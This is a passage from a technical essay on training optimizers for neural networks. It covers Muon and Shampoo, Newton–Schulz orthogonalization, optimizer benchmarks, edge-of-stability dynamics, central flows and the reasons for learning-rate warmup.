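Zhang, Islamov and colleagues explain the crossover by comparing convergence bounds for sign descent and normalized gradient descent, both with momentum. The comparison depends on a ratio r, which is the largest total change in the gradient's components when no weight moves by more than 1, divided by the sharpness. For d weights, r lies between 1 and d, and sign descent gains from larger batches only if r is below the cube root of d. For the two-dimensional valley, the cube root is 1.26. The ratio is 101/100 = 1.01 when the valley lies along an axis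 and 200/100 = 2 when it is turned by 45 degrees, so the bounds favor sign descent at large batch sizes in the first position and at no batch size in the second. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues sorted their experiments into these cases by which optimizer had won, so the explanation is post hoc until someone measures r in the networks.

Scaling each weight separately is a conditional result for language models, because it follows from the earlier AdaGrad argument and the easily checked fact that most tokens are rare. Adam's running averages are an empirical rule, and so is its advantage over well-tuned gradient descent in any particular network. A restricted system that knew AdaGrad would have good reason to try something like Adam. But if it compared Adam with gradient descent on a small model with small batches to save computation, it could easily conclude that gradient descent was better.

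## Update rules for whole matrices: Shampoo and Muon

AdamW scales each weight's update separately, so it can't correct for a valley that runs diagonally to the weight axes. Full AdaGrad can, but it needs too much storage. Shampoo and Muon lie between these two methods. Most of a large transformer's weights are in matrices that multiply a layer's inputs, so both methods work on the gradient of each matrix as a whole.

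Take a layer with four weights and the gradient

[0.505 0.495]
[0.495 0.505]

The gradient matrix has singular values, or stretching factors, of 1 and 0.01. All four entries are positive, so Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount. That step is a multiple of the matrix of four ones, which has singular values 2 and 0, so it makes no change in the weaker direction. Muon's step is the identity matrix times the negative of the learning rate. Its singular values are equal, so it changes the layer equally in both directions. If the layer's inputs or outputs are rotated, Muon's step rotates with them, but Adam's doesn't.

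### Steepest descent in the spectral norm

The step that lowers the loss fastest depends on how one measures the size of a step. Limiting the sum of the squared changes gives gradient descent, limiting the largest change to any single weight gives sign descent, and limiting the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of the step, gives Muon.

The derivation needs only the singular value decomposition, which writes the gradient as G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ. The σᵢ are the nonzero singular values, the uᵢ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and so are the vᵢ. To first order, a step D changes the loss by

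σ₁(u₁ᵀDv₁) + … + σₖ(uₖᵀDvₖ).

If D has a spectral norm of at most 1, it can't make any vector longer, so each term in brackets is at least −1. The loss can therefore fall by at most σ₁ + … + σₖ, and the step

D = −(u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uₖvₖᵀ)

achieves this. In matrix notation, G = UΣVᵀ and D = −UVᵀ. The step keeps the gradient's directions and replaces every nonzero singular value by 1. Muon applies the same operation to the running sum of past gradients that ordinary momentum uses, and multiplies the result by the learning rate.

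Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, gave a reason to measure steps this way. They considered a single linear layer with squared error, n_in inputs and n_out outputs, and assumed that every input vector has length √n_in. A step D then changes the output by a vector of length at most ‖D‖√n_in, where ‖D‖ is the spectral norm, and this leads to the bound

L(W + D) ≤ L(W) + ⟨∇L(W), D⟩ + ½(n_in/n_out)‖D‖².

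The middle term is the first-order change from above. The step that minimizes the right-hand side is −UVᵀ times a number proportional to the sum of the singular values. Muon leaves that number out and takes the step length from the learning-rate schedule. In a transformer, the assumption about input length holds for any matrix that comes directly after a normalization layer whose learned scales are 1.

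The bound also holds with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, because it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Minimizing that version gives gradient descent. The spectral version guarantees a larger decrease, by the factor

(σ₁ + … + σₖ)²/(σ₁² + … + σₖ²).

The squared sum of the singular values, divided by the sum of their squares, is only 1.02 for singular values of 1 and 0.01. It rises to about 110 if there are 999 values of 0.01 alongside the 1. Keller Jordan and colleagues, who introduced Muon in 2024, observed that a few directions dominate the updates for transformer matrices. They guessed that the many weak directions still matter for learning, as rare words do.

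But the advantage depends on the inputs. If they spread evenly over all directions, the loss of the linear layer curves equally in every direction, and gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. The mathematics gives a reason to try the spectral norm, but we would have to look at the inputs of real layers to know whether that reason applies.

### Shampoo without its averages

Vineet Gupta and colleagues had published Shampoo in 2018, as an extension of AdaGrad to matrices. It keeps two sums for each weight matrix and uses both to precondition the gradient:

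L ← L + GGᵀ
R ← R + GᵀG
W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, L and R together have about 34 million entries, twice as many as the matrix itself. Full AdaGrad's preconditioner would have 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries.

Bernstein and Newhouse asked what happens if L and R contain only the current gradient. Then L = UΣ²Uᵀ, so L^(−1/4) = UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, and in the same way R^(−1/4) = VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ. The product is

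UΣ^(−1/2) · Σ · Σ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = UVᵀ,

which is the direction Muon uses. (If some singular values are zero, the inverse roots apply only to the others.) Adam has the same relation to sign descent, which is what remains of it without its averages.

This explanation of Shampoo is post hoc and leaves out the averages that Shampoo uses. A version of Shampoo had by then won one of the two tracks of the 2024 AlgoPerf competition, which compares training algorithms on fixed hardware. Bernstein and Newhouse cited that win as a sign that the spectral norm deserved attention.

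### Newton–Schulz iteration

Computing a singular value decomposition for every weight matrix at every step is too slow, but UVᵀ is well known in numerical analysis as the orthogonal factor in the polar decomposition. This decomposition writes any square matrix as an orthogonal matrix times a symmetric one that only stretches, G = (UVᵀ)(VΣVᵀ), much as a complex number can be written as a direction times a size. UVᵀ is also the closest orthogonal matrix to G in the Frobenius norm.

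Newton–Schulz iteration approximates it with nothing but matrix multiplication, at which the processors used for training are very fast. It starts from X = G/‖G‖_F, so that all singular values lie between 0 and 1, and repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX.

XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, and its singular values are the cubes of X's, so each step replaces every singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³. A value of 1 stays at 1, and smaller positive values rise towards it.

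They rise slowly, however, because each step multiplies a very small value by only about 1.5. Muon therefore uses a polynomial with a steeper start. *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton–Schulz Orthogonalization* (2026) gives its coefficients, which are the same for all five steps:

x ← 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

The table follows the two singular values of the example through both versions.

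| Step | Cubic, from 0.01 | Muon's polynomial, from 0.01 | Muon's polynomial, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.118 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.051 | 1.093 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.699 | 0.70 |

The cubic would need eleven steps to bring 0.01 above 0.7. Each cubic step takes two matrix multiplications and each quintic step takes three, so the totals are 22 for the cubic and 15 for the quintic. With the quintic's steep start, the singular values never settle at 1 but keep jumping between roughly 0.7 and 1.1. Five steps are also too few for much smaller singular values, and one that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.47.

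Jordan and colleagues chose the coefficients to maximize the slope at zero while keeping the final values between 0.7 and 1.3. The search is ordinary numerical work, but the width of the allowed range came from training runs, in which errors of up to 30 percent did not worsen the loss.

### The derivation came before the records

David Carlson and colleagues had derived orthogonalized gradients by 2015. They bounded the loss of restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of neural network, in terms of spectral norms and then minimized the bound. They computed the step with a singular value decomposition and used no momentum. In 2022, Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried a related method on ordinary networks, orthogonalizing each gradient and then averaging the results. Well-tuned gradient descent with momentum still outperformed their best setup.

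Bernstein had been writing about steepest descent in the spectral norm for several months when he and Newhouse posted their paper in September 2024. Its appendix recommended computing UVᵀ by Newton–Schulz iteration. They had adapted the iteration from a formula in a textbook on matrix functions, and learned only after posting that Kovarik had published it in 1970 and Björck and Bowie in 1971. They sent the paper to Jordan, who announced Muon early in October. On October 15, Muon replaced AdamW in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, and made training 35 percent faster. In *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, Bernstein reports that Muon used methods from this line of work.

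Theory therefore suggested the method before the method had set any record, but gave no assurance that it would work. Bernstein and Newhouse wrote that they hoped better norms might lead to faster training, and the experiments of 2022 had given little reason to expect this. Jordan and colleagues found by trial that momentum has to come before orthogonalization.

They also found that AdamW should still update the input vectors and the output layer. Bernstein and Newhouse's argument supports a different rule for the input vectors. Each token selects a single column of the input matrix, so it is natural to limit a step by the length of its longest column rather than by its spectral norm. The theory gives no such reason for the output layer, although Zhang, Islamov and colleagues later found that Adam matters most there.

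### How much precision Muon needs

If Newton–Schulz iteration turns the singular values σᵢ into sᵢ instead of 1, the step still decreases the loss to first order as long as every sᵢ is positive, because the decrease is σ₁s₁ + … + σₖsₖ. If all the sᵢ are off by the same factor, only the length of the step changes. In the example, both values end at about 0.70, so the result is almost exactly the ideal step with a learning rate 30 percent lower. *Convergence of Practical Muon with Finite Newton-Schulz Iterations and Nesterov Momentum* (2026) proves more generally that Muon with momentum converges at the same rate as with exact orthogonalization, up to a constant, if the sᵢ stay positive and the ratio of the largest to the smallest stays bounded, even if they are not close to 1.

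Low precision affects the best learning rate, as Shulgin predicted, and *Beyond the Ideal* (Shulgin, Alrashed and colleagues, 2025) derives by how much. Let δ be the largest error in any singular value of the step. With exact gradients, the best learning rate is proportional to 1/(1 + δ), and the bound on the remaining gradient grows by a factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). In the example, five iterations of Muon's polynomial leave δ at 0.30, which gives a factor of 1.9, while five cubic iterations leave it at 0.92, which gives a factor of 25.

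With noisy gradients, the best learning rate is proportional to (1 + δ)^(−1/4). Momentum should also discount old gradients faster when precision is low, since the best weight for the newest gradient grows like √(1 + δ).

Shulgin and colleagues checked this on a language model with 124 million weights, using a newer iterative method called PolarExpress. After 6,000 training steps, the best learning rate was about 0.03 with two iterations and about 0.05 with five. The theory correctly predicts a lower learning rate with fewer iterations, but it underestimates the difference. Its formula for noisy gradients can lower the learning rate by at most 16 percent, because δ must be below 1, while the measured drop was 40 percent. Higher precision also widened the range of settings that worked well. Most of the improvement in the loss came from going from one iteration to three.

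### Benchmarks and weak baselines

Developers of new optimizers regularly claim large gains over AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers claimed to reach the same loss 1.4 to 3 times as fast, most of them twice as fast. Hardly any had come into use for large models.

A weak baseline can produce such a claim. Several earlier comparisons took AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen, Hall and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a model of 100 million weights by changing only the learning rate in that recipe. An optimizer twice as fast as untuned AdamW might therefore be no faster than tuned AdamW. Giving both optimizers the same settings is also unfair, because Lion, a variant of sign descent, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with 0.1.

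They compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per weight. For models of up to 520 million weights, they tuned each optimizer separately in six combinations of model and data size, changing one setting at a time and cycling through the settings until no change helped. They extrapolated the settings for the largest model from these results. They compared losses only at the end of training, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once, while the learning rate falls.

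No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Optimizers that scale each weight separately were less than 20 percent faster on average. Those that multiply the gradient by matrices, including Muon and Shampoo's relative Soap, were about 30 percent faster on the smaller models but only about 10 percent faster at 1.2 billion weights. These speedups are measured in training tokens, not time. Even a well-implemented matrix method can take up to 10 percent longer per step, which could cancel most of the gain on the largest model.

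Muon was the best of the eleven optimizers with small amounts of data, but Soap and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. A competing benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two variants of AdamW above Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute this mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, where averaging out noise matters more, while Wen, Hall and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000.

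### Fixing the size of the weights

The shrinking gain may have come from weight decay and not from Muon. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, replaced weight decay with a rule they call Hyperball, which works with any optimizer. Let u be the optimizer's step for a matrix W, let N(X) be X divided by its Frobenius norm, and let R be the Frobenius norm of the initial weights. The rule is

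W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u)).

The weights therefore keep their initial size, and the learning rate sets how far each step rotates them. The motivation comes from scale-invariant weights, where only the direction of W affects the loss and weight decay acts by changing how fast that direction rotates (see the section on scaling settings up).

On models with 1.2 billion weights, Muon with ordinary weight decay needed about 10 percent fewer training tokens than AdamW, in line with the earlier benchmark. With Hyperball it was 20 to 30 percent faster, and the advantage grew with the length of training. At 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball ended with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, though Wen, Dang and colleagues chose the settings for both runs by hand.

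Hyperball's benefit is less uniform on a public benchmark that counts the steps a small model needs to reach a loss of about 3.28. AdamW took 5,625 steps and Adam with Hyperball took 4,875, but Muon took 3,325 with or without Hyperball. In a separate test on a model with 130 million weights, Hyperball gave Muon a lower loss at every training length from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens. Most of this evidence comes from the group that proposed Hyperball.

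### Equal data and equal time

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues measured both tokens and time in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026). They trained language models of 17.7 and 33.6 million weights and small image transformers on a single processor. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task, then ran the best one with five random seeds. They looked at the test data only after settling every other choice.

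With the same amount of data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 pairs of runs. Its average loss over training was 3 to 4 percent lower on language and 17 to 22 percent lower on images. With the same training time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead by 3 to 7 percent on language. The optimizer took 56 to 70 percent of the training time with Muon, compared with 6 to 9 percent with AdamW.

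Operation counts explain part of this. For a square matrix of width m, five steps of three matrix multiplications take 30m³ operations. The forward and backward passes take about 6m² operations per token, so for a batch of B tokens the overhead is 5m/B. Akhtar and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per step, which makes the overhead 47 percent at their larger model's width of 384. At a width of 4,096 and with Olmo 3's batch of 4.2 million tokens, it is 0.5 percent. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying their ranking by time to large models.

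In a single run, they also found that using three Newton–Schulz steps instead of five saved 22 percent of the time and raised the average loss by 0.7 percent. With just one setting drawn at random from the 23, Muon's average loss was 14 percent above its best, compared with 8 percent for AdamW. A user who can run only a few trials may therefore see less of Muon's advantage.

### Use in large models

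Wen, Hall and colleagues name Moonshot AI's language model Kimi K2, which was trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip, as the notable exception to AdamW's dominance. The blogger varunneal also names GLM 4.5, which, like Kimi K2, is a Chinese model. PyTorch now includes Muon.

The library offers three rules for scaling the step to the shape of the matrix, which suggests that theory has not settled the choice. Bernstein's follows from requiring that a step change typical outputs by the same amount whatever the shape, which gives the factor √(n_out/n_in). Jordan's original rule is the same but never lets the factor fall below 1. Moonshot's makes the typical change to a single weight equal to AdamW's, so that users can keep the learning rate they tuned for AdamW. Under Bernstein's rule, a matrix with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs gets a step four times as large as a matrix with these numbers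 reversed. The step is twice as large under Jordan's rule and the same size under Moonshot's.

### Grading the parts

Given the spectral norm, the step −UVᵀ is a general result, and so is the standard Newton–Schulz iteration. Anyone with a book on numerical linear algebra could have derived both. The choice of norm is a conditional result because it depends on layers multiplying their inputs by matrices, which is clear from the network's definition, and on normalization keeping those inputs at a steady size. Hyperball's fixed norms are also conditional because they depend on scale invariance.

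The five steps, the 30 percent tolerance, the placement of momentum and the use of AdamW for the output layer are empirical rules. Muon's advantage over AdamW is also an empirical finding, and no theory has predicted its size.

A restricted system could thus derive the core of an optimizer that competes with AdamW without any information about Adam. It would have more trouble judging how good that optimizer is. As with Adam, a test that uses little compute could mislead it, because on a small language model Muon can take more training time than AdamW and yet save a larger share of tokens than it would on a large model.

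## Choosing the step size: the classical limit and what networks do near it

Every update rule so far leaves the learning rate η to the user, and the Marin recipe retunes it for each experiment. In the quadratic valley, η had to stay below 2/S, where S is the sharpness. On other functions, a step with η below this limit is still guaranteed to lower the loss if the sharpness is at most S everywhere along the step, and the guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/S. This rule from numerical analysis is a general result because it doesn't rely on any facts about networks.

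### Measuring the curvature or searching along the line

A numerical analyst who had to choose η might begin by estimating S. Power iteration does this without storing the Hessian. It starts with a random vector v of length 1, computes Hv, scales the result back to length 1 and repeats. Each product takes only one extra gradient, because for a small number ε

Hv ≈ (∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w))/ε.

The vector turns towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in size, and the length of Hv approaches the size of that eigenvalue.

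The other classical option, a line search, doesn't require S. The backtracking version starts with a large η and halves it until the loss falls by at least some fraction, say a tenth, of η‖∇L(w)‖². In the valley ½(100x² + y²), starting from (1, 1) with η = 1, it rejects six values and accepts 1/64, which is below the limit of 1/50.

Neither method became standard for training networks. Each trial in a line search takes another forward pass, about a third of the computation of an ordinary training step. The test is also unreliable with stochastic gradients, because a step that lowers the loss on one batch may raise it on the rest of the data. Measuring the full loss at every step would take too much computation in a large run. Estimates of S from single batches are also noisy.

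These objections don't apply when the data set is small enough to use all of it at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tested the classical advice in this setting in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They compared setting η to 1/S, with the sharpness S measured at every step, with keeping η fixed at 1/S for the initial sharpness. The fixed learning rate often made the loss go up, which the classical rule is meant to prevent, but it trained the network much faster. They didn't test a line search, but one that requires the loss to fall at every step would have rejected many of the steps in the faster run.

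### The edge of stability

The explanation lies in how the sharpness changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. At a very small learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose throughout training, except for a brief dip at the start. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose to 200, which is 2/η, and gradient descent became unstable, as the theory predicts. The weights swung back and forth along the steepest direction, farther with each step, and after about 215 steps the loss jumped. On a quadratic, the swings would have kept growing. In the network, the loss resumed falling over longer spans, though it often rose from one step to the next. The sharpness stopped rising and hovered at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability.

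Cutting the learning rate η mid-run from 2/200 to 2/300 made the sharpness rise at once and stop only at the new limit, which shows that the learning rate had been holding it down. With momentum, the sharpness leveled off at (2 + 2β)/η, the higher limit that the quadratic theory gives for that method. The same behavior appeared in convolutional networks, in networks with batch normalization and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training.

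A learning rate small enough to avoid the edge can make training much slower. In a VGG network with batch normalization, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the path that gradient descent would take with infinitesimally small steps. A stable learning rate would therefore have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. Training with η = 0.16, for which the limit on the sharpness is only 12.5, took 329 steps.

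These results undercut proofs that assume the sharpness stays below 2/η or the loss falls at every step. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues include the 2019 clipping theorem among these proofs. The results also support Tran and colleagues' suggestion that the optimizer bounces between the walls of a ravine.

### Why the swings don't grow forever

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the mechanism by keeping one more term of the Taylor series than optimization theory usually does. A modified version of the valley shows how it works:

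L(x, y) = 50(1 + y)x² + 2.5(y − 0.1)²

The curvature across the valley, in the x direction, is 100(1 + y), so the walls get steeper as y increases. The minimum is at x = 0 and y = 0.1, where the curvature is 110. With η = 0.02 the limit is 100, so gradient descent can't settle there. Each step changes the coordinates to

x ← −(1 + 2y)x
y ← 0.9y + 0.01 − x².

Starting from x = 0.01 and y = 0, this gives:

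| Step | Size of x | Curvature across the valley |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 106.4 |
| 17 | 0.049 | 107.7 |
| 22 | 0.099 | 106.6 |
| 28 | 0.162 | 99.5 |
| 33 | 0.118 | 94.7 |
| 42 | 0.064 | 100.1 |
| in the long run | 0.100 | 100.0 |

While x is tiny, y moves towards its minimum and the curvature passes the limit. Then x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows by up to 15 percent per step. By step 17, x² is large enough to push y back, and by step 28 the curvature has dropped below 100 and the swings begin to shrink. The cycles get smaller until x alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. If the curvature had stayed fixed at 110, the magnitude of x would have passed 20 by step 42.

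The same thing happens in general. Let u be the steepest direction, x the distance the weights have swung along it, and S(w) the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w).

The middle term changes sign with x and produces the swings. The last term doesn't change sign, because x is squared, so every step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness. This effect is stronger when the swings are larger.

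In the example, the swings make the loss higher than it was at the start. A network can also reduce its loss in many other directions. If we add a term −z to the example, as Damian and colleagues do in theirs, z grows by 0.02 at every step regardless of x and y, so the loss falls over time. They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes progressive sharpening and covers only one unstable direction, but in longer runs several directions usually reach the limit.

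The mechanism is not specific to networks. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behavior and proves why gradient descent on it ends with a sharpness close to 2/η.

### Central flows

When several directions are unstable, the swings along them influence one another and often become chaotic. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) average over the swings rather than follow each one, and describe the smoothed path with a differential equation they call a central flow.

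For one unstable direction, the average of x is zero, so the middle term in the expansion disappears. The average of x² remains, and we can write it as σ². The smoothed weights then follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

They find σ² from the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value keeps it there:

σ² = −2 ∇L(w)·∇S(w)/‖∇S(w)‖².

At x = 0 and y = 0 in the example, the loss has gradient −0.5 in the y direction and the sharpness has gradient 100. This gives σ² = 0.01, which matches the swings of 0.1 in the table. The theory also predicts that the swings add σ²/η to the average loss, which is 0.5 here. The loss never rises along the central flow, so the jumps in a training curve come from the swings.

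Central flows also offer a new explanation of RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. A simplified version of RMSProp divides the entire gradient by a single running root mean square, √v. When the steps are too long, the swings grow and the gradients get larger, which raises v and shortens the steps. At the edge of stability, the actual step size η/√v therefore hovers around 2/S, the largest stable value at the current weights. Finding that value directly would require power iteration, but RMSProp reaches it with one gradient per step.

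The user's η now affects the step size only indirectly, by setting how strongly the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, where 2/S is larger. A higher η can slow progress at first but speed it up later. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed this push from their equations, the flow drifted into sharper regions and made slower progress in the long run. Ordinary RMSProp, which has a separate scale for each weight, behaves similarly, but its scales also depend on the gradient in a way that makes them less efficient than scales chosen from the curvature alone.

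The tests covered six kinds of network, including a transformer, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training and closely predicted the smoothed loss and the size of the swings, even with three unstable directions at once. The ordinary continuous approximation, which ignores the swings, drifted away from the weights. The central flow's predictions got worse at high learning rates and after large jumps in the loss, and they were somewhat less accurate for RMSProp. They were also less accurate with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, than with squared error. The derivation is informal, and the equations take so much computation that all the tests used small networks. Every test also used the full data at each step.

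### Adding momentum: rod flow

AdamW also has momentum, which those central flows leave out. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability*, treat two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod and write equations for its center and extent. With momentum, the running average of gradients oscillates with the weights, so the rod includes both. Adam's average of squared gradients hardly oscillates, because squaring removes the sign, so they can treat it as smooth.

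For Adam, the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after each weight has been rescaled by Adam's own factors. Experiments from 2022 had found that it settles at

(2/η)·(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

This is the quadratic limit for momentum again, with the learning rate adjusted because Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁. With β₁ = 0.9, the limit is 38/η, nineteen times the limit without momentum. Regis and Chewi suggest this may be one reason Adam tolerates a wide range of settings.

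On three small networks, rod flow followed the center of Adam's path several orders of magnitude more closely than the approximation without swings. Those runs used β₁ between 0.4 and 0.8. Rod flow becomes less accurate as momentum increases, possibly because the weights start to repeat every four steps instead of every two. The match is therefore least certain near the usual β₁ of 0.9. Rod flow also requires full-batch gradients.

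### Stochastic gradients

With small batches, the sharpness often doesn't settle at a value that can be predicted from the learning rate alone. Higher learning rates and smaller batches both keep it lower. Part of the reason is that curvature varies between batches. Suppose that in one direction half the batches have a curvature of 20 and the other half 180. The average is 100, so full-batch gradient descent is stable at η = 0.018. But a step on the first kind of batch multiplies the error by 0.64, and a step on the second kind multiplies it by −2.24. Together they multiply it by −1.43, so stochastic gradient descent diverges.

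*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) proposes a different measure, batch sharpness, which is the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The paper proves that training becomes unstable once batch sharpness is slightly above 2/η, even if full-batch sharpness is still below that limit.

The measurements in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) fit this only loosely. In a run with 2/η = 200 and batches of 100 examples, batch sharpness reached about 183, while full-batch sharpness, the older measure, was closer to the limit at about 200. Under full-batch gradient descent, full-batch sharpness was 208. No theory yet predicts the path of a stochastic run as accurately as central flows predict that of a deterministic one.

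### What a restricted system would conclude

The limit of 2/S is a general result, and self-stabilization follows from a third-order Taylor expansion. Mathematicians could have derived both without training a network, but they would have had little reason to study what happens at the limit, since the classical advice is to stay below it. Progressive sharpening, which drives networks to the limit, is an empirical finding that still has no full explanation. Jastrzębski and colleagues had seen the sharpness rise and then peak in stochastic runs before Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured it precisely. Operation at the edge of stability therefore follows from the theory only if progressive sharpening is assumed, and the explanations of it came after it was observed.

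A restricted system that followed the textbook would choose a learning rate that is too low, and it would see no sign of the mistake because the loss would fall smoothly. On the VGG network, it would need fifty times as many training steps. It could correct the error with little compute by trying higher learning rates on a small network and seeing that the loss still falls. To find out why, it would need only 5,000 images and power iteration, which any course in numerical linear algebra teaches.

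## Raising the learning rate at the start: warmup

According to classical theory for stochastic gradients, the learning rate should decrease during training, because near a minimum only smaller steps can average out the noise. Yet nearly every large run begins by raising the learning rate. Progressive sharpening makes this more puzzling, because if the curvature rises during training, the safe step should be longest at the start.

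### How the practice began

In 2016, the designers of ResNet used a low constant learning rate for the first few epochs. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, introduced the gradual increase that most recipes now use. They wanted to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour by spreading batches of 8,192 images over 256 processors. These batches were 32 times the usual size of 256, so they also multiplied the learning rate by 32, from 0.1 to 3.2. They argued that one large step has the same effect as 32 small ones if the gradient hardly changes over the small steps. That assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes quickly.

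| Batch size | Learning rate in the first five epochs | Validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 0.1, then a jump to 3.2 | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | rising steadily from 0.1 to 3.2 | 23.74% |

Raising the learning rate in a single jump was worse than no warmup at all. The error spiked when the rate changed, and training never fully recovered. When the rate rose steadily instead, large-batch training nearly matched small-batch training. The warmup lasted five epochs, or about 780 steps, and its exact length made little difference.

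The original transformer, also from 2017, used a schedule that *Weighted Transformer Network for Machine Translation* (2017) writes, for step t and width d, as

η = d^(−1/2) · min(t^(−1/2), t · 4000^(−3/2)).

"Attention Is All You Need" raises the learning rate linearly for the first 4,000 steps and then lowers it in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. For a model width of 512, the rate peaks at about 0.0007. The paper's transformer used post-norm, meaning layer normalization after each residual addition. Xiong and colleagues later showed that this placement was part of the reason it needed warmup.

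Nobody has settled how long warmup should last. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5 percent of training steps as typical for pretraining, but Olmo 3 used 2,000 steps, about 0.14 percent of its run. *The Warmup Dilemma* (2025), on speech recognition and translation, uses 50,000 steps and says it is critical to tune both the warmup length and the peak learning rate.

### Unreliable averages in Adam

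Adam divides each weight's step by √v, and in the first few steps v is estimated from only a few gradients. *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) proposed this small sample as the reason for warmup. At the first step, Adam scales the weight's update by 1/|g|, where g is the weight's gradient. If g has a normal distribution with mean zero, this factor has infinite variance because g can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

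"On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond" tested the idea on a transformer that translates German into English. Its training loss settled near 10 without warmup but fell below 3 with it. Updating only v for the first 2,000 steps, with the weights frozen, avoided the failure without any warmup. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, which limits how large the scale factor can get, also avoided it, but the model ended up much worse than with warmup.

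The variance argument is incomplete. Adam's first step moves every weight by η regardless of the gradient's size, as the worked example showed, so an erratic scale factor doesn't make that step long.

We can also check the theory numerically. RAdam, a variant of Adam by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, multiplies the learning rate by a factor calculated from only β₂ and the step number. For β₂ = 0.999, the factor is 0.22 at step 100 and 0.65 at step 1,000. For β₂ = 0.95, the value used to train current language models, it is already 0.98 at step 100. If unreliable averages were the only reason for warmup, these models would need only about 100 steps of it. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training*, tried RAdam with β₂ = 0.95 and found its built-in warmup insufficient.

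### First steps that change the network too much

Kosson and colleagues instead asked in what sense the early updates are too large. They trained the GPT-2 model with 124 million weights for 5,000 steps, on batches of 480 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Their schedule held the learning rate constant after warmup and lowered it over the second half of the run, so the peak and the decay were the same for every length of warmup. Runs without warmup progressed faster at first, then fell behind and stayed behind.

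They found three causes and removed them one at a time.

The first is Adam's bias correction for momentum, which is exact only when every gradient is the same. If the gradients are independent noise, it makes the update too long by a factor of

√((1 + β₁ᵗ)/(1 − β₁ᵗ)).

If successive gradients are uncorrelated and similar in size, Adam's bias-corrected update with β₁ = 0.9 is about 4.4 times its later length at the first step and 1.1 times at the twentieth. Warmup still helped when Kosson and colleagues switched to a variant of Lion that gives every update the same length.

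The weights are also smaller at the start of training than later, so a step of a given length rotates them further. An optimizer that fixed the angle of rotation, much as Hyperball does, reduced the benefit of warmup but did not eliminate it.

The remaining cause is that early in training the gradients of different examples point in similar directions, so a step pushes the outputs for all the examples the same way. By Kosson and colleagues' formula, for a layer with many inputs and a batch of B examples, a step of fixed length changes the outputs √B times as much when the gradients are aligned as when they are almost pure noise. For a batch of 480, that is a factor of 22. When the researchers measured the alignment during training and shortened the steps accordingly, warmup no longer helped, although the final loss was slightly worse than with ordinary warmup.

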